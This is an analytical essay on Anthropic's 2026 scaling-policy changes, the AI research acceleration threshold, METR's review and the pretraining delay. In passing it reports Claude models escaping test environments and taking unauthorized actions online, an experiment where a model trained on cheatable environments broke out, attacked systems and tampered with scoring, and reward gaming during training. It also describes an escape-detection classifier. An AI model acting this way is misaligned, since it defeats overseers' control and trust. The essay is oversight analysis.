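The dispute is about what Anthropic led people to believe about the policy, which it always had the right to amend. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". As an example, he cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for saying that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger pointed to the promise in version 1.0 and called the conditions "very clear".

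In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, Hubinger said in his defense that he had only claimed the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. The response was that a company has not committed to pausing at a line if it can move the line when it gets there.

Anthropic's early statements support the critics. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause commitment as perhaps "the most notable aspect of the RSP" and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally". In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement", including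 his own.

Some of the harshest critics did not want the old rule back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later. They objected because people had relied on the promise, for example when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or how much to criticize it, and the company had benefited from their trust. Mowshowitz also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay to one stage of training is a weak test of that prediction.

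Anthropic's defenders replied that the new Risk Reports and Roadmap would do more for safety than a threat to pause that nobody expected the company to carry out. Karnofsky argued that the old policy had worked mainly by making safety goals public, so that missing them would be embarrassing. His best example was protection against jailbreaks, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He expected ambitious but achievable goals to work better than impossible ones.

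Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to see it more positively. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow, and they valued the reports' coverage of models used only inside the company. They still worried that Anthropic was "grading its own homework" and that dropping the pause commitment made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

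The reports and goals only partly replace the old duty, because they don't require anyone to stop. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### What version 2.2 would have required in November 2026

Anthropic judged in November that it had met its AI research threshold. If it had not replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, whether it had to stop pretraining would have depended first on which of the version 2.2 thresholds that finding matched.

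Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic would consider it crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

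Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year by multiplying factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after pretraining. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The example in the current policy comes to only 81-fold, partly because it has no separate factor for improvements after pretraining. Without that factor, the older calculation would still give about 138-fold.

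The numerical test in version 2.2 would also have counted growth that came only from spending more on computers, which the current test excludes. A company could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, so the November finding does not prove that Anthropic would have crossed AI R&D-5.

The relevant clauses of version 2.2, in order, would have worked like this:

1. **Required safeguards (section 2).** AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic also had to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training any model that reached it, so it would have had to spell out the ASL-4 standard first.
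2. **Burden of proof (section 3).** If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. A company that expected AI to double the pace of its research would have struggled to make that case for its next model, at least for AI R&D-4.
3. **Further assessment (sections 4 and 5).** With ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic could train models above AI R&D-4, but it also had to check that they were far enough from any threshold that needed stronger protection. A model at AI R&D-5 would have failed that check.
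4. **Permission to continue (section 6.1).** Anthropic could deploy a model, or even store it, under ASL-3 safeguards only if the model was far enough from the next thresholds. A model at AI R&D-5 would not have qualified.
5. **The pause (section 6.2).** The only clause that ordered a halt to pretraining applied until Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard. It did not mention ASL-4.

If the finding matched only AI R&D-4, version 2.2 would not have required a halt or stronger security for model weights, but Anthropic would have had to write the case about misaligned models. If it matched AI R&D-5, the policy would clearly have required stronger security for model weights. It is less certain that the policy would have required a halt, because Anthropic had already met the only security standard named in the pause clause.

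A halt is still the more natural reading for AI R&D-5, because it would make little sense to let Anthropic finish training a model it wasn't allowed to store. Karnofsky also understood the old policy to require "a unilateral pause or slowdown" at that threshold. He was arguing for replacing the policy, which gave him a reason to stress its severity, but he had also spent about a year working on it full-time.

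Even on that reading, Anthropic might have been able to start pretraining in November. The pause clause required Anthropic to compare a model in training with an existing model that needed stronger security, and to stop the run once the new model was at least as capable. Applied to ASL-4, the clause would have required Anthropic to stop a run partway through, and only if it already had a model at AI R&D-5. Its newest released model had not crossed even the current threshold.

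A halt would have lasted until Anthropic met the ASL-4 standard, which Karnofsky estimated could take years. The other way to end it was to invoke the footnote about competitors. Anthropic would have had to conclude that a less careful rival had crossed the threshold or was about to, get its board to approve weaker requirements, and publicly acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own.

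## Deciding whether the AI research threshold has been reached

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold, but it based the finding on models it has yet to build. The evidence about existing models puts the company's pace close to the threshold, and nobody can say with much confidence whether it is above or below. Under the policy, the finding leads to reports and safety projects rather than a halt. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly linked the finding to the measures it announced 20 days later.

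### What counts as dramatic acceleration

The dispute in autumn 2026 was about the part of the threshold called "dramatic acceleration", which means a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold gain in one year into an 81-fold gain.

The total alone does not settle whether a company has met the threshold, because it also matters where the gain came from. An imaginary company with that baseline could have any of these years:

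| Year | Computing power | Algorithms | Combined gain | Does it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | No, this is the baseline |
| Driven by AI | 3× | 27× | 81× | Yes, if AI tools explain the better algorithms and the trend looks set to speed up |
| Driven by spending | 27× | 3× | 81× | No, the extra progress came from buying computers |
| Mixed | 9× | 9× | 81× | Arguable, since each source supplied half the extra progress |
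| Offset | 1× | 9× | 9× | No, AI only made up for a standstill in computing power |

In the year driven by AI, algorithms improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three times as fast as usual, not twice as fast. Computing power still grows at its ordinary rate, so the algorithms have to supply the whole increase.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since it adopted version 3.0 in February. In April, it said that readers had found some of the language unclear, including the wording about AI doubling the rate of progress, and it put a clearer definition into version 3.1. It said on its website that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance, but the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better reflect what the company had meant. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters, such as the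 powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the threshold for novel weapons.

Version 3.4 excluded the offset case in the table. Anthropic reasoned that if a slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out the gains from AI, progress might continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The amendment took effect on 8 July, one week before the assessment date of the company's next Risk Report. Although the timing looks awkward, the exclusion probably did not decide the result, because the evidence in the report suggested that progress was speeding up, not holding steady.

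### Why it is hard to credit the gain to AI

Anthropic can measure how fast its models improve, but it cannot observe how fast they would have improved without AI, because it has no comparable group of researchers who worked without Claude over the same period. Its computing power, staff and training methods all changed while its AI tools improved, so any estimate of AI's share of the improvement depends on a guess about what the other changes would have achieved alone.

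Another approach is to work out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double overall progress, and then check whether they are that much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made such an estimate. Ajeya Cotra works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, but had no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the unpublished evidence. The estimate has three steps:

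1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labor.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone do not produce proportionally faster discoveries. Cotra assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function. Labor must then speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
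3. **From the start of the speedup to today.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, so Cotra settled on roughly 10 times.

A tenfold speedup in this sense is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, which is a larger gain than giving each of them nine assistants. Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, which fits the estimate surprisingly well.

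The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second step would give about 3 to 5 times if labor counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, and 8 to 27 times if it counted for one-third. Self-reports anywhere from 3 to 27 times would therefore fit some reasonable version of the formula, and people's impressions of their own speed are only a rough guide. The calculation does show that doubling overall progress would require a very large change in how researchers work. A company whose staff felt only twice as productive would be far from the threshold.

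### What Anthropic found in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, assessing the company's position as of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy required the report to cover every model publicly available on that date. The report also discussed an unreleased internal model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described this model as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the top of the company's range, and reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

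Anthropic had two main kinds of evidence about automated research. The first was its models' scores on research tasks, which were no longer very informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that the best of these tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to show how much better a new model was. The second was evidence about the pace of progress, including "leading indicators", which should change before the scores of finished models do.

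Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" and concluded that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that the leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued into July.

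Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public saw only the part of this assessment that suggested the threshold had not been reached.

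### METR's review and its figures

On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a broader study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR had also reviewed the corresponding section of the February report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text of the February report after that review, so the company had already shown some willingness to change its wording in response to outside criticism.

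For the new study, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also had access to Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data.

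According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of its findings depended on redacted evidence. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

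METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the AI research threshold, which METR calls the "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is based on how fast capabilities are growing. A company could double its pace of progress while its current models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

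METR mainly objected to how Anthropic had described its results to the public. It calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording was accurate but implied a distance from the threshold that the data could not support. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

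The broader study covered progress up to October. Its main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

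The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean the company's acceleration is smaller than it looks. METR also suggested that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. Including them helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models. An outsider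 who relied on public models would therefore have noticed the acceleration late or not at all.

All of these scores come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a grader can check. Research also involves choosing which questions to pursue, and the index is less informative about that. Some coverage omitted this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

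METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. As a rough calculation, if progress is at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other factors for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so its actual pace is only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. To reach the threshold, Anthropic must double both the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI and the pace it would expect now without that help. On these figures, that would require about 2.36 times its old pace.

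That calculation may set the threshold too high. AI tools were already helping researchers during part of METR's comparison period, so the pace without AI may have been lower than the baseline, which would put Anthropic closer to the threshold than calculated. Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that the company had already crossed it. This is consistent with the view of the researchers who leaned the other way about July, since there had been three more months of progress. But Cotra counted "about twice as fast" as a doubling, and someone applying a stricter standard could accept the same evidence and disagree.

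### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public while METR finished its work. A company that does this in the United States must file a prospectus describing the main risks of the business to investors. Anthropic rewrote the prospectus paragraph on the threshold twice in fifteen days.

In the original filing of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened to it and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any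 current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict this. Anthropic wrote there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff. METR (2026) had reached a similar view in September, when it tested an early version. It found the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR wrote its summary of these findings before it finished its broader study, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

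Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the policy lets the company count progress that it will "observe or expect". Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on an index. Its newest model scores 19 points above the best one from a year earlier, so the pace it has observed is 1.9 times normal. It expects its next model, due in six months, to score another 14 points higher. That would be a gain of 33 points in 18 months, or 22 points a year, which is 2.2 times normal. The company could then correctly report that its newest model had not taken it past the threshold and that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected.

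Counting expectations makes sense because much of Anthropic's evidence comes from "lagging indicators", as the company acknowledged in the filing. A test score shows how good the research behind a finished model was, but by the time the score arrives, the company has moved on to the next model. If Anthropic waited until the scores proved a doubling, it would recognize the threshold only after passing it, as it admits it did with an earlier acceleration.

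The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic would not let it discuss them. The policy also does not specify how soon the expected acceleration must occur. A doubling expected next spring and one expected in three years could both fit the text, although the first would be much more urgent.

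Anthropic had little to gain from exaggerating. The finding added a serious warning to a prospectus nine days before the shares began trading, though some investors may have welcomed the idea of faster research. The finding also supports one of Holden Karnofsky's arguments for rewriting the policy, that the old duty to pause created pressure not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold. After Anthropic removed that duty, it declared the threshold met even though the evidence from existing models was still ambiguous.

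### What the finding requires, and what Anthropic has published

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plan for automated research applies. The plan includes security projects and alignment assessments, but the policy sets no deadline for any of them after a finding that the threshold has been met. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training, using or releasing models.

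Anthropic had completed only part of the plan by 10 November. It had its automated method for finding jailbreaks and considered its main security project broadly achieved. But its central records of AI development were not due until January, and three weeks earlier it had retired its alignment goal that had a target date. The company had met the threshold before finishing the preparations it had planned, which is a reason for caution even if no deadline had passed.

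The basis of the finding also limits which other duties apply. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, and a finding about expected models does not clearly make any current model highly capable. The 30-day deadline for a separate risk analysis applies only when a finding is about a model already in internal use. As Anthropic worded it, the November finding was not about such a model, so the deadline did not apply. Otherwise, the analysis would have been due by 10 December.

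One of the policy's promises to delay does take expected models into account. It covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The only deadline that certainly applies is for the next Risk Report, which is due by 14 February 2027, six months after the last one. Anthropic must discuss in that report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

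Anthropic has published little about the finding. It wrote in the November filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. It had earlier said in the system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. Two days after the filing, Zinner looked for a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. When Anthropic updated the policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current policy.

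Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The summary draws on the article's headline and opening lines and does not identify which part. Version 3.4 has no formal activation procedure, so the phrase may just refer to the November finding. The summary is weak evidence that Anthropic took any further step.

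### Whether the finding led to the November measures

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted better alignment and security for its next generation of models. He did not mention the threshold in the paragraph giving that reason. He attributed the pause in general release to weak misuse classifiers.

A connection between the finding and the measures is still plausible. Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it was considering what the finding implied, and Amodei announced the measures on 30 November. The 14-day bar on using new models to build more capable ones addresses the same danger as the threshold. A company that expects AI to double its pace of research has good reason to check each new model before using it to build the next.

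The dates fit other explanations just as well. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments over the summer, and Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, before any of the filings. METR published its findings on 5 November. Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI in a statement on 18 November. Some of the measures may also be older than the finding, since Anthropic had been moving technical staff to safety work for months.

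The sequence of events therefore does not show that the finding caused any of the measures. A statement from Anthropic that it delayed a training run or restricted a model because the threshold had been met would be better evidence, as would an internal record of that reasoning. Such a statement would fit naturally in the reports Anthropic has promised on the implications of the finding.

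## Testing the pretraining delay against the policy

On the public evidence, Anthropic's pretraining delay is not part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 did not require the delay, the company had not added it to the policy by 2 December, and it could have started the run in November without breaching the policy. Amodei called the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral actions". The best argument that the delay does fall under the policy is that Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met in the same month it had planned to start training.

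### Threshold safeguards and Risk Reports

For models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls. If it had found a serious flaw in those controls, keeping that promise might have required a delay. There is no public sign of such a flaw. Amodei described a higher standard for the next generation of models, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that internal security did not contribute to the incidents the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. For sabotage by misaligned models, the company plans only to describe the risk in its reports.

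The plan for automated research gives a stronger argument. Once the plan's threshold is met, Anthropic "will" keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, but the records were not due until 1 January. It may have delayed its next pretraining run until it could record it properly, in which case the delay would implement the policy.

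But the plan does not require training to wait for the records, and Anthropic has not offered this explanation. The timing may not fit either. Amodei did not give the date of the decision, but if the run was due to start in early November, Anthropic must have postponed it before announcing the finding.

The delay more closely resembles the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which do not bind Anthropic. Under them, a developer at the same threshold should be able to argue that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its model weights. Amodei gave better security for weights as one of his two reasons for waiting, but he did not specify how high the new standard is, so it may still be far below the recommended one.

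The duty to publish Risk Reports did not require Anthropic to delay pretraining, because the reports do not have to cover a model that the company has not begun to train. If Anthropic publishes the next report on the last permitted day, 14 February 2027, the report must describe the company's position as of 15 January or later, and pretraining may have started by then. Even so, Anthropic would not have to assess the model while it was still in training.

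Two decisions under the policy's procedures could still have caused the delay. After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what it means for development plans, so they could have postponed the run because of the August report. The officer could also have refused to approve the run in November. Either decision would count as implementing the policy, but Anthropic has not reported either. The August report rated the risk from automated research as low, and Amodei described the new standard as a recent decision.

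### The promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic promises to delay development if it is about to build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Whether the first condition is met is arguable. Anthropic expects future models to take it past the AI research threshold, and the delayed model could be one of them. But it is hard to call that model imminent when its first stage of training has not begun.

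The second condition fails on Amodei's own account. Amodei wrote, in the paragraph StanislavKrym copied, that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One could reply that a few months is a long time in a race where six weeks is "very substantial", so a rival three months behind would not catch up "soon". The commenter RogerDearnaley also thought OpenAI had slowed down by about as much this autumn because of its own safety problems. These points might support a claim that Anthropic has a useful lead, but they are not clear evidence of one, and the company has not made that claim.

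The form of the delay doesn't match this promise either. If the promise applied, Anthropic would have to delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Instead, Anthropic postponed one training run until January and continued its other research.

Anthropic has not invoked its promise to match careful competitors, which applies only if it has "strong evidence" that every rival that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The summer's incidents suggest that some rivals can't, since models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments.

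Anthropic's promise to match a single competitor's better safeguard never requires a delay. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, but even if that pause counted as a better safeguard, Anthropic would have had to make only a "significant effort" to match it.

Outside these three cases, the appendix allows but does not require Anthropic to take "cautionary action, such as refraining from training", which describes the November decision well.

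### The two aims and the Roadmap's deadlines

Of the delay's two aims, security and alignment, only security still has a dated goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic revised several of its goals on 19 October, shortly before the run was due to start:

| Goal | Deadline | Change in autumn 2026 | Connection with the delay's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New | None directly |
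| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Slight: it deals with misuse of Anthropic's products |
| Central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Both: theft of models and tampering with training |
| Proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New | None directly |
| List of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic added two areas | Security |
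| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired | Alignment |

The central records best match a January start. Anthropic wants them partly to prevent theft and partly to check that neither people nor AI models have manipulated its training. It could record the whole run if it started in January, but the record-keeping system might not have been ready for the first weeks of a run that started in November. Amodei did not mention the records in his paragraph on the delay, so the matching dates may be a coincidence.

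The main security goal has a much later deadline, 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic expanded the goal to cover the physical security of its data centers and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centers of its own. The deadline was the same in the May version of the Roadmap, so Anthropic made the goal harder without giving itself more time.

Anthropic also seems to have become more optimistic about isolated networks, one of the strongest protections against theft. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had started using some of the necessary controls and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The current goals don't include a date for this.

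The comparison is less favorable on alignment. Anthropic retired its only dated alignment goal six weeks before Amodei announced that alignment was one reason for the delay. It still plans to update the public version of Claude's Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new one, but that plan concerns publication and takes effect only after training.

In the archived text, Anthropic set no alignment standard that it had to meet before pretraining, so keeping the old goal would not have determined whether the run could start. Amodei's "higher standard" therefore has no counterpart in either the archived or the current Roadmap.

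### When Anthropic will be satisfied

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a measure of that progress or named an outside judge. January is the only deadline, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not given a start date for the run.

Under the Roadmap's goals, the delay could end on 1 January if "satisfied" meant that the central records were working, or last until July if it meant that Anthropic had completed a strong majority of its security improvements. None of the goals would show whether the company had made enough progress on alignment.

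Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, according to Johnson. They may be able to judge whether the company has made the improvements it wanted, but Anthropic has not announced that the run depends on their approval. The company also regularly briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust on model training, so the trust should learn of an extension even if the public does not.

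The law Amodei proposes would give companies less discretion. Lifland quotes his proposal that companies complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model. The government could block the training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. During its own delay, Anthropic judges the risk itself and also bears the cost of waiting longer.

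A precise standard would be hard to write. Lifland expects disputed judgments about blocking models to be unavoidable given the current state of the science, though he would rather the government made them than trust companies to weigh their own risks. The standard would be hardest to write for alignment. For security, Anthropic could count more things, such as the accounts with standing access to model weights, a number it has already been reducing.

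A long extension seems unlikely, because Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The public has no way to predict what he would do in cases between a January start and a full stop.

### The pause that followed the summer's incidents

Anthropic had paused some training earlier in 2026, for a more specific reason. The three incidents it disclosed on 30 July happened because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident like the first three. It said a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as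 serious.

Anthropic described its response in a post on 31 August, which Axios covered the same day in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks, it had also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practice. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was.

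The tests restarted after Anthropic fixed particular weaknesses. It built a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape its test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to better-isolated systems and set rules for outside testers. It adapted the classifier for reinforcement learning so that training wouldn't teach models to evade it. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

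The "exit criteria" in Axios' report belong to an earlier project. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders could not check them, but the teams at least knew what they had to achieve. The company may have similar internal criteria for the January run, although the only standard Amodei mentioned was the company's own satisfaction.

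Anthropic used a clear test for another pause that spring. It stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because of problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It had to fix and recertify each flagged environment before using it in another training run.

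One advantage of the November delay over the summer pause is that Anthropic announced it while it was still in progress and, by its own account, without an incident to force it. The company disclosed the summer pause only when it was mostly over. Nolan quotes the AI commentator Roon, who welcomed the summer pauses but wanted companies to act "proactively" next time, as Anthropic has now done. Anthropic has not met the demand of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

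### What continued, and what a delay to pretraining can achieve

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. In a footnote quoted by Rojas, Amodei wrote that this work "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers can test new methods on small models and use the best methods in the large run, so a run that starts later can be more efficient.

In the policy's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, six weeks of research would let Anthropic get about 13% more from the same computing power. The gain could be larger if AI is already speeding up the research, or smaller if the best ideas have to be tested at full scale. Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days also assumes that research continues.

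Even a short pretraining delay postpones dangers that a hold on general release cannot. Once a model exists, even if it is never released, someone can steal its weights, the company's own staff and systems can use it, and it might try to break out of the company's systems, a risk that Anthropic now takes seriously. A release hold mainly prevents misuse by customers. But delaying the next model does not make the existing ones safer.

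The benefit for alignment is less certain, because much of what Anthropic has learned about misalignment concerns training after pretraining. In one experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

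Anthropic can also correct problems of this kind after pretraining. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during reinforcement learning. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. If the company mainly wants to improve environments like these before January, it could have done much of that work during pretraining, unless it needed the same people for both jobs.

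## Testing the 14-day bar on using a new model to build its successor

Anthropic could drop the 14-day bar without breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy, which, as of 2 December, set no waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use. But keeping the bar for years could postpone dangerous AI for longer than the pretraining delay will.

### What the rule covers

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted Amodei's wording of the rule in full. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will keep the new model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company is adopting the rule "as an experiment", so it can change or end it at any time.

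"The frontier" could mean the best model in the world or the best that Anthropic has built. On the first reading, a new Claude model that trailed OpenAI's best would be exempt. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a model can speed up Anthropic's research even if a rival has a stronger one. Smaller and cheaper models would usually be exempt on either reading.

Anthropic would also need a way to tell whether a model advances the frontier. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so Anthropic could use it to make a model much better at research without changing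 the model's pretraining loss.

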